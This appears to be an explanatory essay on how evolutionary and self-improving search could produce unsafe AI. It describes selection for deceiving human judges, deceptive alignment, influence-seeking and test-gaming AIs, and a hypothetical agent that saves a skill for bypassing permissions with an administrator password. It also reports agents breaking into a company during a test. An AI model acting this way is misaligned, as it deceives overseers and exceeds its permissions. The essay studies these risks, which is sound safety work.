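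Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage has three members and B's has one. A's lineage stays at three, while B's grows to four after three generations and 512 after ten. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's lineage takes over despite its slow start.

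Even if people reward only current performance, they also select for the ability to design successful descendants. A program's exponent is at least as high as that of any of its descendants, because their lineages are part of its own.

#### Why fitness need not rise

Suppose each program can design only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last. Average fitness then falls towards zero, because there are no alternatives to select from. This is an extreme case, but it shows that programs don't necessarily improve just because they design their successors. Harris also notes that a temporarily worse design may be a necessary step towards a better one.

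He then looks for conditions that would guarantee improvement. If every program has some minimum chance, η, of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the long-run growth rate can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can still fluctuate indefinitely.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest value the tree allows, and almost all programs end up with fitness close to that value.

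This works because a locked lineage never loses its growth rate. If its fitness is 1.9, it grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation, and any slower-growing group ends up with a negligible share. Locked copies preserve good designs as an archive does, but they also keep competing and multiplying.

The guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so fit that its offspring outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be useless. This can happen repeatedly.

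High average fitness may not ensure safety either. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the expected outcome can be terrible even when almost every program is good.

#### Selection for deceiving people

Suppose human judges allocate the computing power, and programs can impress them either by being capable or by deceiving them. Harris assumes that the two contributions add up:

fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

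He also assumes that programs pass on capability and deception independently. The population then approaches the maximum of both if η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit.

Suppose capability can add up to 8 to a program's fitness and deception up to 2. The most capable honest program has a fitness of 8, while an equally capable deceptive one has a fitness of 10. If locked lineages of both start the same size, the deceptive one is about nine times as large after ten generations. Making programs more capable doesn't remove the selection pressure towards deception, because deception still adds to whatever capability contributes.

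The result depends on deception and capability being independent. If deceiving the judges used computing time that a program needed for its tasks, more deception would mean less capability, and the fittest program might be only slightly deceptive or not deceptive at all. Deception could also reduce a program's fitness if judges punished it when they found it. Moloch's Bargain offers weak evidence of the pressure Harris describes, since misrepresentation rose slightly when simulated audiences chose between sales pitches.

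Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the advantage of deceiving people, but he acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

Harris's model leaves out much that might matter in practice. Its AIs can't communicate, form coalitions or respond to other lineages, so the model can't settle whether competition between AIs favours harmful traits, as Dan Hendrycks argues. Programs and people in the model don't adapt to each other's behaviour, and a program can't change how it designs successors in response to the rest of the population.

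The tree also rules out combining code from several programs. Existing systems do something similar. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, for example, one agent can learn from another lineage. In such a system, a useful or deceptive technique could spread between lineages, and the growth of a single lineage would be a poorer guide to its success. The theory consists of proofs about a simplified population and includes no experiments.

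### Programs with goals of their own

The button spreads even though nothing in the sorting program represents spreading as a goal. If the company removes the button, the advantage disappears, but a program that searched for ways to get copied might find another.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches for outputs, plans or strategies that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in the bottle only as a result of a person's search for a design that would. Neither is an ordinary evolved sorting program.

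An evolved program can itself be an optimiser. To find its matrix multiplication method, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched with gradient descent. People had asked for that optimiser and could read its code. Hubinger and colleagues instead discuss optimisers that emerge because internal search helps with some other task. They call these mesa-optimisers, from a Greek word for "below", because they arise beneath the search that produced them. Their paper is mostly about neural networks, but much of the argument applies to any search that improves a system through small changes, including genetic algorithms.

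#### Why selection might favour internal search

A program can handle a task with rules that the outer search has already worked out, or it can work out a solution when it meets the task. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of options. The optimisation available for each task is:

(P − f(x)) / N + x

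P is the total effort of the outer search and N is the number of different tasks. The program's own search contributes x bits to each task, and the outer search needs f(x) bits to find a program that can do this. The outer search puts the rest of its effort into rules for particular tasks.

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and finding a program that contributes 10 bits per task uses 500 of them. With 10 tasks, fixed rules provide 1,000/10 = 100 bits per task, while internal search provides 500/10 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 tasks, fixed rules provide only 1 bit per task and internal search provides 10.5. Internal search provides more than fixed rules when there are more than 50 tasks.

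In the model, each task needs a completely different solution, which makes general rules seem harder to find than they are. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model. They also argue that a preference for short programs favours internal search, since a general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze.

Other conditions make internal search less likely. If the evaluator rewards speed, fixed rules have an advantage because searching takes time. Gradual improvement may also fail to produce a planner if a partial one is useless, though a language model could write a complete one in a single edit.

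#### Why the goal might differ from the score

Selection tests what a program does, and different goals can produce the same behaviour during a test. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Its goal may be to reach doors or to reach red things. Only a maze with blue doors, or with other red objects, would show which.

A substitute goal may also be easier to pursue. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left more descendants, but people mostly care about things like food, company and avoiding pain. A child who had to work out how a stubbed toe would affect its chances of reproducing twenty years later would be very slow to learn to avoid pain. But goals that once led to more descendants can stop doing so, for example when people decide not to have children.

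Hubinger and colleagues draw an analogy between evolution and gradient descent, but warn that it doesn't hold up under close scrutiny. For instance, DNA specifies a brain only indirectly, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. An indirect description favours compact designs, which may make internal search more likely.

#### Behaving well until selection ends

The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a program with a different goal from the intended one performs well because it expects the search to change it otherwise. For this to happen, the program must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to it, understand what the search selects for, and expect the threat of being changed to end.

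In one example, an agent plays five rounds on a small grid. The designer wants it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The search can change the agent only after the first two rounds. If the agent goes to B in the first round, the search gives it the designer's goal, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its own goal and can reach B in the remaining three. More testing in the first two rounds would not distinguish this agent from one that has the designer's goal.

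In an evolutionary search, the corresponding threat is being deleted or not being copied. A program that understood this might behave well until someone released it. But many evolved programs will lack at least one of the requirements; a sorting program, for example, has no model of the company that tests it.

#### Evidence for learned planning

Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory rather than examples, and said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They acknowledged that optimisers have no precise general definition, which makes them hard to identify. Their argument also assumes that internal search leads to a coherent goal, an assumption they said needs more study.

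Later research has found signs of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence "suggestive of" an internal search in an agent whose *model-free* training gave it no explicit model of the game for planning ahead. The researchers could read plans for the board from the agent's internal state, and the agent sometimes seemed to consider variations on a plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how another Sokoban network plans.

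These studies support the claim that training can produce internal planning that nobody programmed. They don't show that such a planner has a different goal from its designers or that it seeks influence, because planning how to push boxes is useful for the task itself.

### Influence-seeking patterns

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that a search through programs that understand the world may find some that seek influence. Such a program would score well in training, because a good score leads people to keep it and use it more. People therefore can't tell from the score whether a program does its job as an end in itself or as a way to gain influence.

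Christiano's argument doesn't depend on a particular training method. He compares influence-seeking programs with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth, all of which can come to dominate a system unless competition or deliberate effort holds them back. The pattern could arise inside one computer or among many interacting systems.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason for concern is that influence is useful for many different goals, and the goal a designer intends is only one of the possible goals. If a search picked at random among capable programs, it might find programs that seek influence more often than programs with the intended goal.

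But a search gradually changes programs that already work rather than picking programs at random, so a program might acquire roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything from seeking influence. Christiano finds this reassuring, but not decisively so. Once programs are sophisticated enough, a small increase in influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a small correction to the goal, and selection would not favour the correction.

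Christiano also doubts that people could remove influence seekers by favouring programs that seem trustworthy, because this would make seeming trustworthy the best way to gain influence. A test could still work if the tester knew something the program didn't, such as which situations were tests. Christiano expects this advantage to shrink as programs become more capable, and any automated tester might itself begin to seek influence.

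The argument is weakest on how common influence seekers would be. Counting possible goals doesn't show how likely each one is, because variation operators and training methods make some much more likely than others. A language model that edits programs has been trained on human writing and code, which may make the intended goal more likely than if goals were drawn at random. The same training may also introduce ideas about gaining influence that random edits would rarely produce.

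#### Seeking to be selected

A related idea is that a program may aim at being selected. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motivations centred on doing well in training and evaluations. It points out that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected answers to tests directly into their code. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking, and calls its analysis of the dangers speculative.

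Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes one motivation in which an AI wants influence after its release and will give up reward to get it. This motivation excludes fixed habits, such as always writing in the expected answer when a test is faulty. The two can look the same in a single test. Changing the test could help separate them, since a fixed habit would stop working, while a program that wanted to be selected might look for another way to pass.

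## Why do the risks change when the system acts on the world?

An evolutionary search produces many bad variants, and in a closed search they usually waste only computing time. When variants act on the world during testing, a bad one can do damage that remains after the search has deleted it.

### One procedure applied to three objects

Suppose the company makes ten altered copies of something, scores them, keeps the best two and repeats. It does this with its sorting program in a sandbox, with headlines shown to real readers, and with an agent that answers customers' emails and can issue refunds and edit accounts.

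| | Sorting program | Headlines | Agent with accounts and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a bad variant can do before the search discards it | Corrupt the test file | Tell thousands of readers that a safe product is dangerous | Refund the wrong people, delete an account, send private data to a stranger |
| Whether the company can undo it | Yes, by restoring the file | Partly, by publishing a correction | Some of it, such as a deleted account that has a backup |
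| What the score can see | Running time and the order of the records | Clicks | Whether the customer's request appears settled |
| What persists after deletion | Code and scores in the archive | Readers' beliefs and shared copies | Payments, sent messages, changed records and saved instructions |

If one agent variant in 100 sends private data to a stranger during its test, a search that tests 100 variants has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. In a sandbox with invented customers, the data is fake and the evaluator only has to reject the variant. When the customers are real, the search has a 63% chance of causing a real leak. A better evaluator doesn't reduce this chance if it scores each variant after it has acted.

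Restoring the previous version of a program may not undo what the new version has done either. Gong and colleagues give the example of a controller for an electricity grid that does well under normal loads but has become worse at handling emergencies. If it causes a series of failures, reinstalling the old controller won't by itself stop them.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try any candidate, gets feedback on each one, and is judged only by its final output. Trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are. The search for a faster sorting program fits this description.

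A control process gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly ten routes and keep the best. Each turn affects where the missile ends up and which turns it can make next, and full feedback arrives too late to use.

Selection and control often occur together. A chess program compares many possible moves, which is selection, but it plays each real game only once, which is control. Demski points out that the program's model of the world limits how well this kind of search can do.

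Demski also counts multi-armed bandit problems, such as choosing which headline to show, as control. In the standard form, showing one headline doesn't change how good the others are, but each display has a real result as well as providing information. This suggests that a process is selection if only its final result matters, and control if every result along the way matters too. Demski considers this the best definition he has found, but an incomplete one, because natural selection is clearly selection even though it has real results throughout. He offers no formal definition and says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction.

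Live testing of agents combines selection with control. The company selects among ten agents, but each agent acts as a controller while it deals with a customer, because it can't take back a sent email and try another. The company's choice of which agents to test also has real consequences.

An agent can also change the conditions under which the company tests the other agents. If one agent refunds everyone who complains, customers may tell each other, and the next agent may score badly because it receives more unjustified complaints. In a closed search, both agents would have faced the same test cases.

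A method that works well for selection can therefore be a poor choice for control. Demski notes that people accept millions of useless training steps if the final network is good, but would hesitate to train a network on a live website, where its performance could drop sharply before it improved. Evolutionary search has the same problem because it often must try poor variants to reach better ones.

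### Circuits that used their surroundings

A search in a physical medium can also use effects that its designers never considered. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* describes a circuit that Thompson evolved in the 1990s by testing every variant on a real chip. The chip was a grid of simple cells whose functions and connections software could change. Each variant was a string of 1,800 bits that configured 100 of these cells.

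The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and its score was the difference between its average output voltages for the two. It had no clock to time the tones, and its cells responded about 100,000 times too fast to measure them directly. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each test took five seconds, and 5,000 generations of 50 variants took two to three weeks. The final circuit appeared to separate the tones perfectly.

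Thompson then fixed as many cells as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Engineers normally restrict how parts of a circuit interact to keep the design understandable, but this search had no such restriction.

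The circuit depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked across the 10 °C temperature range of the search, but made errors when Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C. When he moved the population to another part of the same chip, the best variant's score fell by about 7%. A different variant worked almost perfectly there, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. Thompson proposed testing each variant on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, so that selection would favour circuits that worked on all of them.

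*The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regularly alternating voltage, from ten transistors. Transistors connected at random rarely oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output to give the search somewhere to start.

Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably, apparently by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, with the circuit board's tracks acting as an aerial. Each test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score.

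Other circuits relied on equipment in the laboratory. Some from earlier experiments worked only while connected to an oscilloscope, because current flowed to ground through it. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

None of these circuits was dangerous, but they show how hard it is to list in advance everything a variant might use. An agent with accounts and tools is surrounded by other programs, stored passwords and people, and an unexpected dependence on one of these could be much more harmful than one on a soldering iron.

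### Why simulated behaviour may not transfer

Testing in simulation prevents accidental dependence on the laboratory, but a simulator contains only what its programmers put in. Bird and Layzell report that the evolved oscillators didn't oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray electrical effects the researchers expected. The real circuits must have used something the simulation left out.

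A robot's evolved behaviour may depend on features of the simulator that real hardware lacks. *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that evolved controllers can fail when real hardware differs from its simulated version in friction, the shape of contact surfaces, sensor noise, motor strength or the delay before the motors respond.

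Even a short delay in a robot's motors can reverse the effect of a correction. Suppose a small robot wobbles five times a second. In simulation, it pushes right whenever it moves left, and the wobble dies down. But the real motors respond a tenth of a second late, which is half a wobble, so the push to the right arrives when the robot is already moving right and makes the wobble worse.

Selection can make this worse by favouring controllers that exploit the simulator's errors, as the evolved aircraft brakes did. A partial solution, suggested by Thompson's proposal, is to score each controller under several levels of friction, noise and delay, but this helps only with differences that somebody has thought to vary.

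Evolving real robots avoids the problem but is slow. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) describes an experiment by John Long's group in which three swimming robots competed to reach a light in a water tank. It ran for ten generations, and the researchers made each new set of tails by hand. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests, which would be impractical with handmade robots.

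A behaviour can also transfer as intended and still become dangerous. Gong and colleagues describe a robot that learns a fast reaching movement in an empty workspace and later uses it near people. The movement works as well as before, but it was tested and approved with nobody nearby.

### How a shortcut becomes a skill

Many AI agents save skills, which are written procedures they can reuse in later tasks. Skills can evolve even if nobody copies or changes the agent, because the agent writes new skills, revises old ones, and tends to keep those that lead to success. A skill's fitness depends on how often the agent uses it or builds on it in later tasks.

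Gong and colleagues discuss a hypothetical coding agent that saves a way of bypassing permissions. In the sorting company, this could happen as follows:

1. The agent has to sort the customer records every night. One night a faulty setting locks the file. The agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to open the file.
2. The evaluator checks that the records are in order and gives full marks. It doesn't check how the agent opened the file.
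3. The agent saves a skill that recommends using the administrator's password whenever a file is locked. It leaves out that this lock was a mistake.
4. Weeks later, another task requires a summary of staff costs, and the payroll file is locked on purpose. The agent finds the skill and opens the file.
5. The company trains a new model on records of successful tasks, including this one. The model learns the shortcut, so deleting the skill no longer removes it.

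The first use may have been harmless, but the skill applies the method to cases where it isn't.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that resetting an agent that saves nothing removes the effect of a bad instruction. A reset may not be enough for an agent that improves itself, because it may have copied the instruction into its memory, its tools or its model's weights. They also warn that a dangerous tool tends to stay in an agent's library once it has proved useful.

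Gong and colleagues propose a way to measure whether selection favours harmful updates:

shift in risk = average harm rate of accepted updates − average harm rate of proposed updates

Suppose an agent proposes two skills, one that causes harm in 10% of uses and one in 30%. If the evaluator always accepts the second because it completes more tasks, the shift is +10 percentage points, from the 20% average of the proposed skills to 30%. If accepted skills are harmful but the shift is zero, the problem is how the agent writes skills rather than how the evaluator chooses between them. To calculate the shift, developers have to keep and test the rejected skills too.

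### Measurements of misevolution

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. The paper found that agents could become less safe as they accumulated memories, and could introduce security flaws when they made and reused tools. This happened even with strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

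#### Harmful steps saved from earlier tasks

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful steps from the task where an agent learned them to later tasks where it repeated them. In one example, a user asks an agent to set up a script that sends local settings files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Later, someone asks only for the standard scripts, and the agent sets up the same leak. Without the skill saved from the first request, the agent handles the second safely.

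The researchers built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Each sequence alternated groups of three malicious tasks with groups of three related harmless ones, nine of each in total, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any change in behaviour had to come from the skills. They tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for evolving skills, all using the language model MiniMax-M2.7.

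All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 then caused harm in that session. A second AI judge counted 14 that caused harm. EvoSkill led to harm in 25–31% of the final tasks with every agent, while SkillOpt led to none. With one agent, SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills that no later task retrieved.

The researchers included the malicious tasks deliberately. When they replaced these tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Agents that didn't save skills also caused almost no harm in the new session. Most of the measured harm therefore required both a malicious task and a method that saved what the agent did in it. The study doesn't show that agents often develop harmful skills from ordinary work.

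A few malicious tasks may be enough to increase harm. In two combinations studied more closely, average harm rose from 16.0% with no malicious tasks to 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. The size of this increase is less certain than its direction, because the 16.0% starting figure is much higher than the 1.5% in the harmless-only runs.

Mao and colleagues also tried checking skills when an agent saved them and again when it retrieved them. With the agent OpenClaw, this reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version reached 5.3% harm and 52.0% completion. When the same controls used only information about usefulness, harm fell to 8.0% and completion rose to 72.0%. Much of the improvement therefore came from managing the library better. The explicit safety checks removed some of the remaining harm,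 but the agent completed far fewer harmless tasks.

Stored memories can have the same effect as skills. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested agents whose memories had changed in harmful ways and found that attacks succeeded much less often after the researchers removed those memories.

#### Harmless skills and harmful requests

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models skills that came from harmless tasks and contained no harmful steps, then tested them on harmless and harmful requests in three benchmarks. On average, the skills raised accuracy on harmless tasks by 10.3 percentage points, and raised the share of harmful requests on which an agent took an unsafe action by the same amount. In one case, an agent without skills refused to microwave a mobile phone, while the same agent with skills recognised the danger but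 did it anyway.

The researchers then evolved the skills for 100 steps on two of the benchmarks, selecting only for performance on harmless tasks. Accuracy rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions by another 4.9. The final skills led to more unsafe actions than the initial ones in every run.

Skills probably increase unsafe actions because instructions for getting things done also help with harmful tasks. Relevant skills led to unsafe actions in 53.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for randomly chosen skills and 39.1% for unrelated text of the same length. Skills written by experts also increased unsafe actions, so evolution isn't the only cause. The harm occurred on harmful requests, so these results don't show that the skills would cause trouble for a user who makes an ordinary request.

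The researchers examined 50 cases in which an agent had acted safely without skills and unsafely with them. In 24 of these, the agent took an unsafe action but failed to complete the harmful task, so counting only completed tasks would have missed part of the effect. Checking each action before the agent carried it out reduced unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. This kind of check suits systems that act on the world because it works before any harm occurs.

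### Is a closed search safe?

A closed search offers protection only until people release the winning variant, and they run the search in order to use that variant.

A harmful program can pass its tests if the harm depends on something the tests leave out. For example, a sorting program might save time by keeping a copy of the customer records in a shared folder. In the sandbox, nobody else can open the folder, and the evaluator checks only the running time and the order of the records. On the company's network, hundreds of people can read the copy. Gong and colleagues describe a similar risk in chip design, where an automatic repair could pass a simulation of the chip's normal functions but weaken its access controls. If engineers reuse the repaired part, later designs will have the same weakness.

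A program that passes many tests can also still fail on rare occasions. If it passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 tests, the program could still fail 0.3% of the time, which would be 30 failures a day if the company uses it 10,000 times a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and played no part in selecting the program. Otherwise the true failure rate could be higher.

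The test environment may also fail to contain what runs in it. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Those agents did not come from an evolutionary search.

A closed search still has an important advantage, because people can examine one program before release instead of letting thousands of untested ones act on the world. They can read its code, test it under new conditions and refuse to install it. These checks offer less protection if the program keeps changing after release. A sorting program stays the same until someone changes it, but an agent that keeps saving skills may soon behave differently from the version they approved.

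## Could software evolve outside human control?

An agent that rewrites its own skills still needs people to run it, pay for it and copy it. Software evolves outside human control only if its variants spread by copying themselves and avoiding deletion, and nobody can decide which ones continue. Researchers have created populations of such software inside computers, where they can study them safely. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI could evolve this way on the open internet.

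### Tierra

The best-known of these populations lived in Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built in the early 1990s. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, describes a block of memory called the soup, which holds about 60,000 instructions. He put a single program into it, the ancestor, whose 80 instructions did nothing except copy it. The population then grew and changed as follows:

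1. A program finds its own beginning and end, which tells it how long it is.
2. It reserves a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time.
3. The copy becomes a separate program with its own simulated processor, and the parent starts on another copy.
4. The computer lets each program run for a moment in turn, so the programs compete for processing time as well as memory.
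5. Occasionally the simulated computer makes a mistake, and a copy differs from its parent.
6. When the soup is nearly full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs. It starts with the oldest, but programs that cause errors move forward in the queue.

Tierra has no test and no score. A program's fitness depends only on how many copies it makes before the reaper deletes it.

Ray had to design a machine language for this, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, so a random change to one instruction always produces another valid one. Programs also refer to locations in code by label instead of by numbered address. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the ancestor's 80 instructions only form these labels. When a program calls its copying routine, the computer searches outwards in both directions for the nearest matching label,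 which may be in a neighbouring program's code.

This made parasites possible. A mutation could cut off the part of a program that did the copying, and the shortened program could still reproduce by running a neighbour's copying routine. One early parasite had 45 instructions, so copying it took a little over half as long as copying the ancestor. Parasites couldn't take over completely because they needed hosts.

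Ray had not programmed any of the strategies that evolved next. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites evolved ways around the immunity. Hyper-parasites then evolved. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite captured the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. Once the parasites were extinct, programs evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded the groups.

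Selection also made copying more efficient. Within a few hours, some programs improved on the ancestor's method by a factor of 5.75. One technique was to copy several instructions instead of one on each pass through the copying loop, which human programmers call unrolling the loop.

#### What Tierra did not produce

Ray hoped to imitate the Cambrian explosion, the period when many major groups of animals first appeared, but acknowledged his results fell far short. Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* suggests that such programs had evolution but "not enough world". It notes that real organisms have a lot of machinery between a gene and a trait. Even the smallest synthetic cell has 473 genes, and its makers didn't know what 149 of them did.

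Ray wrote the first self-copying program himself, so Tierra can't show how self-copying begins. In a more recent digital soup, programs began to copy themselves spontaneously. Cicala (2026) found in *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* that the tasks in the environment shaped how these programs copied themselves, and that copying changed how they came to solve the tasks.

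No program in Tierra could escape either. The programs ran only in Tierra's own language, so they were just data to the real computer, like the text in a word processor. Ray chose this design partly because evolving programs written for real machines could be hard to eradicate.

Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve when programs copy themselves and share resources. It is weaker evidence about AI, because companies don't normally develop AI systems by letting them copy themselves and keeping whichever ones spread.

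### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection could shape AI even while people were still building it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions. There will be many different AIs, some will spread more than others, and new ones will inherit features of the successful ones.
2. Competition will weaken people's control over which AIs spread. Companies and armed forces that hand more decisions to AIs will beat those that hesitate, so safety measures will have less effect.
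3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, which helps something spread at the expense of others. Such behaviour doesn't require a selfish intention.
4. The usual exceptions won't apply. Animals may help their relatives, or others who can return the favour, but advanced AIs won't be related to people and may not need their help.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of the future if those AIs are also more intelligent than humans. For example, an AI that is willing to break the law when it wouldn't be caught has more options than one that never breaks the law, so a company that uses it may outcompete a company with a law-abiding AI. AIs could also evolve quickly, since many generations could pass within one human lifetime.

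The third premise depends on what counts as selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses the word for any trait that expands AIs' influence at people's expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. A coding assistant that does exactly what its users ask could be selfish in this sense. The broad definition makes the premise more plausible but the conclusion less alarming, because an AI can be selfish in this way without resisting people or seeking power.

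### Domesticated and feral software

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the same conditions, because dogs differ, their traits are heritable and some have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then predicts traits typical only of blind selection, in which nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

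They rely on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces". Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, with several dimensions. One is how accurately offspring inherit traits. Another is how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. A third is whether small changes usually have small effects, which lets a population improve gradually. Boudry and Friederich add further dimensions on which AI differs from typical natural selection. Tierra shows the contrast clearly:

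| | Tierra | Commercial AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random errors | Mostly engineers who expect a change to help |
| Size of a typical change | One or a few instructions | Sometimes a complete redesign |
| Source of inherited features | Usually one parent | Several earlier models, including competitors' |
| What determines which variants spread | Self-copying and survival | Choices by developers, customers and regulators |

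Boudry and Friederich consider human choice the most important of these differences. They count AI as domesticated as long as people control its reproduction, and by this test it still is. An AI goes feral if it begins copying itself without supervision. They agree with Hendrycks that a long competition between feral AIs would be a grave danger.

Domesticated doesn't mean safe, however. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could likewise breed AIs to be lethal.

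#### Does competition make technology less safe?

Boudry and Friederich also question whether competition erodes safety. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer.

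They acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate. A regulator can study the few ways a reactor is likely to fail, but a general-purpose AI can fail in many unrelated ways, and its developers may not understand how it works. The comparison with aviation has another weakness. A plane crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers, whereas an AI may harm people who never bought it, or do damage that nobody traces back to it, which gives customers less reason to choose a safer product.

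#### Evolution that AIs direct themselves

Boudry and Friederich argue that even AIs that escaped human control might not undergo the blind selection that Hendrycks's argument requires. Intelligent AIs could plan their own successors, keeping some features and removing others, as a breeder does. People would still have no control over this process, and Harris's theory of self-designing AIs shows that selection can act on the lineages if some AIs have more successful descendants than others.

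### The exchange in PNAS

In a paper published in PNAS on 20 April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that evolvable AI, whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. Boudry replied with a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, and the three researchers answered on 2 July.

The original paper argues that the danger could arrive before AI matches human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals although it has no intelligence. Eiben and colleagues had made a similar point about evolving robots, which might do serious harm through numbers and cooperation, as ants and wasps can. The danger depends on how well something spreads and what resources it takes. A program that copies itself efficiently could use electricity and computers that people need,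 even if it had no goal of harming them.

Müller's group also expects AI to evolve faster than organisms, partly because it could borrow useful features. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. A language model could predict what it needs in order to copy itself, then find code that provides it.

Boudry and Friederich, by contrast, argue that natural selection explains less when lineages borrow from one another, because descent becomes tangled. This may be true, but borrowing has helped antibiotic resistance spread among bacteria. Tangled descent therefore makes an evolutionary process harder to describe without making it safer.

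#### How close is AI to going feral?

The original paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem setting. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the programming tests that determined which agents reproduced. He is right about that, and none of the agents survived by escaping that selection process. But the system automated much of the breeder's work, since nobody had to approve each parent or change.

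Freely available AI models are a harder case because thousands of people can copy and modify them after release. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than breeding, because hobbyists, platforms and criminals may favour traits that the developer tried to remove. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which thousands of farmers bred crops without a central plan. He argues that such varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will evolve towards the same selfish type.

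Whether natural selection or a human breeder produced a criminal's AI matters little to its victims, but it matters more for prevention. As long as people choose which variants to copy, laws can target those people, and the copying may stop when they do. Once variants copy themselves, arresting the person who released them no longer stops the spread.

#### Precaution

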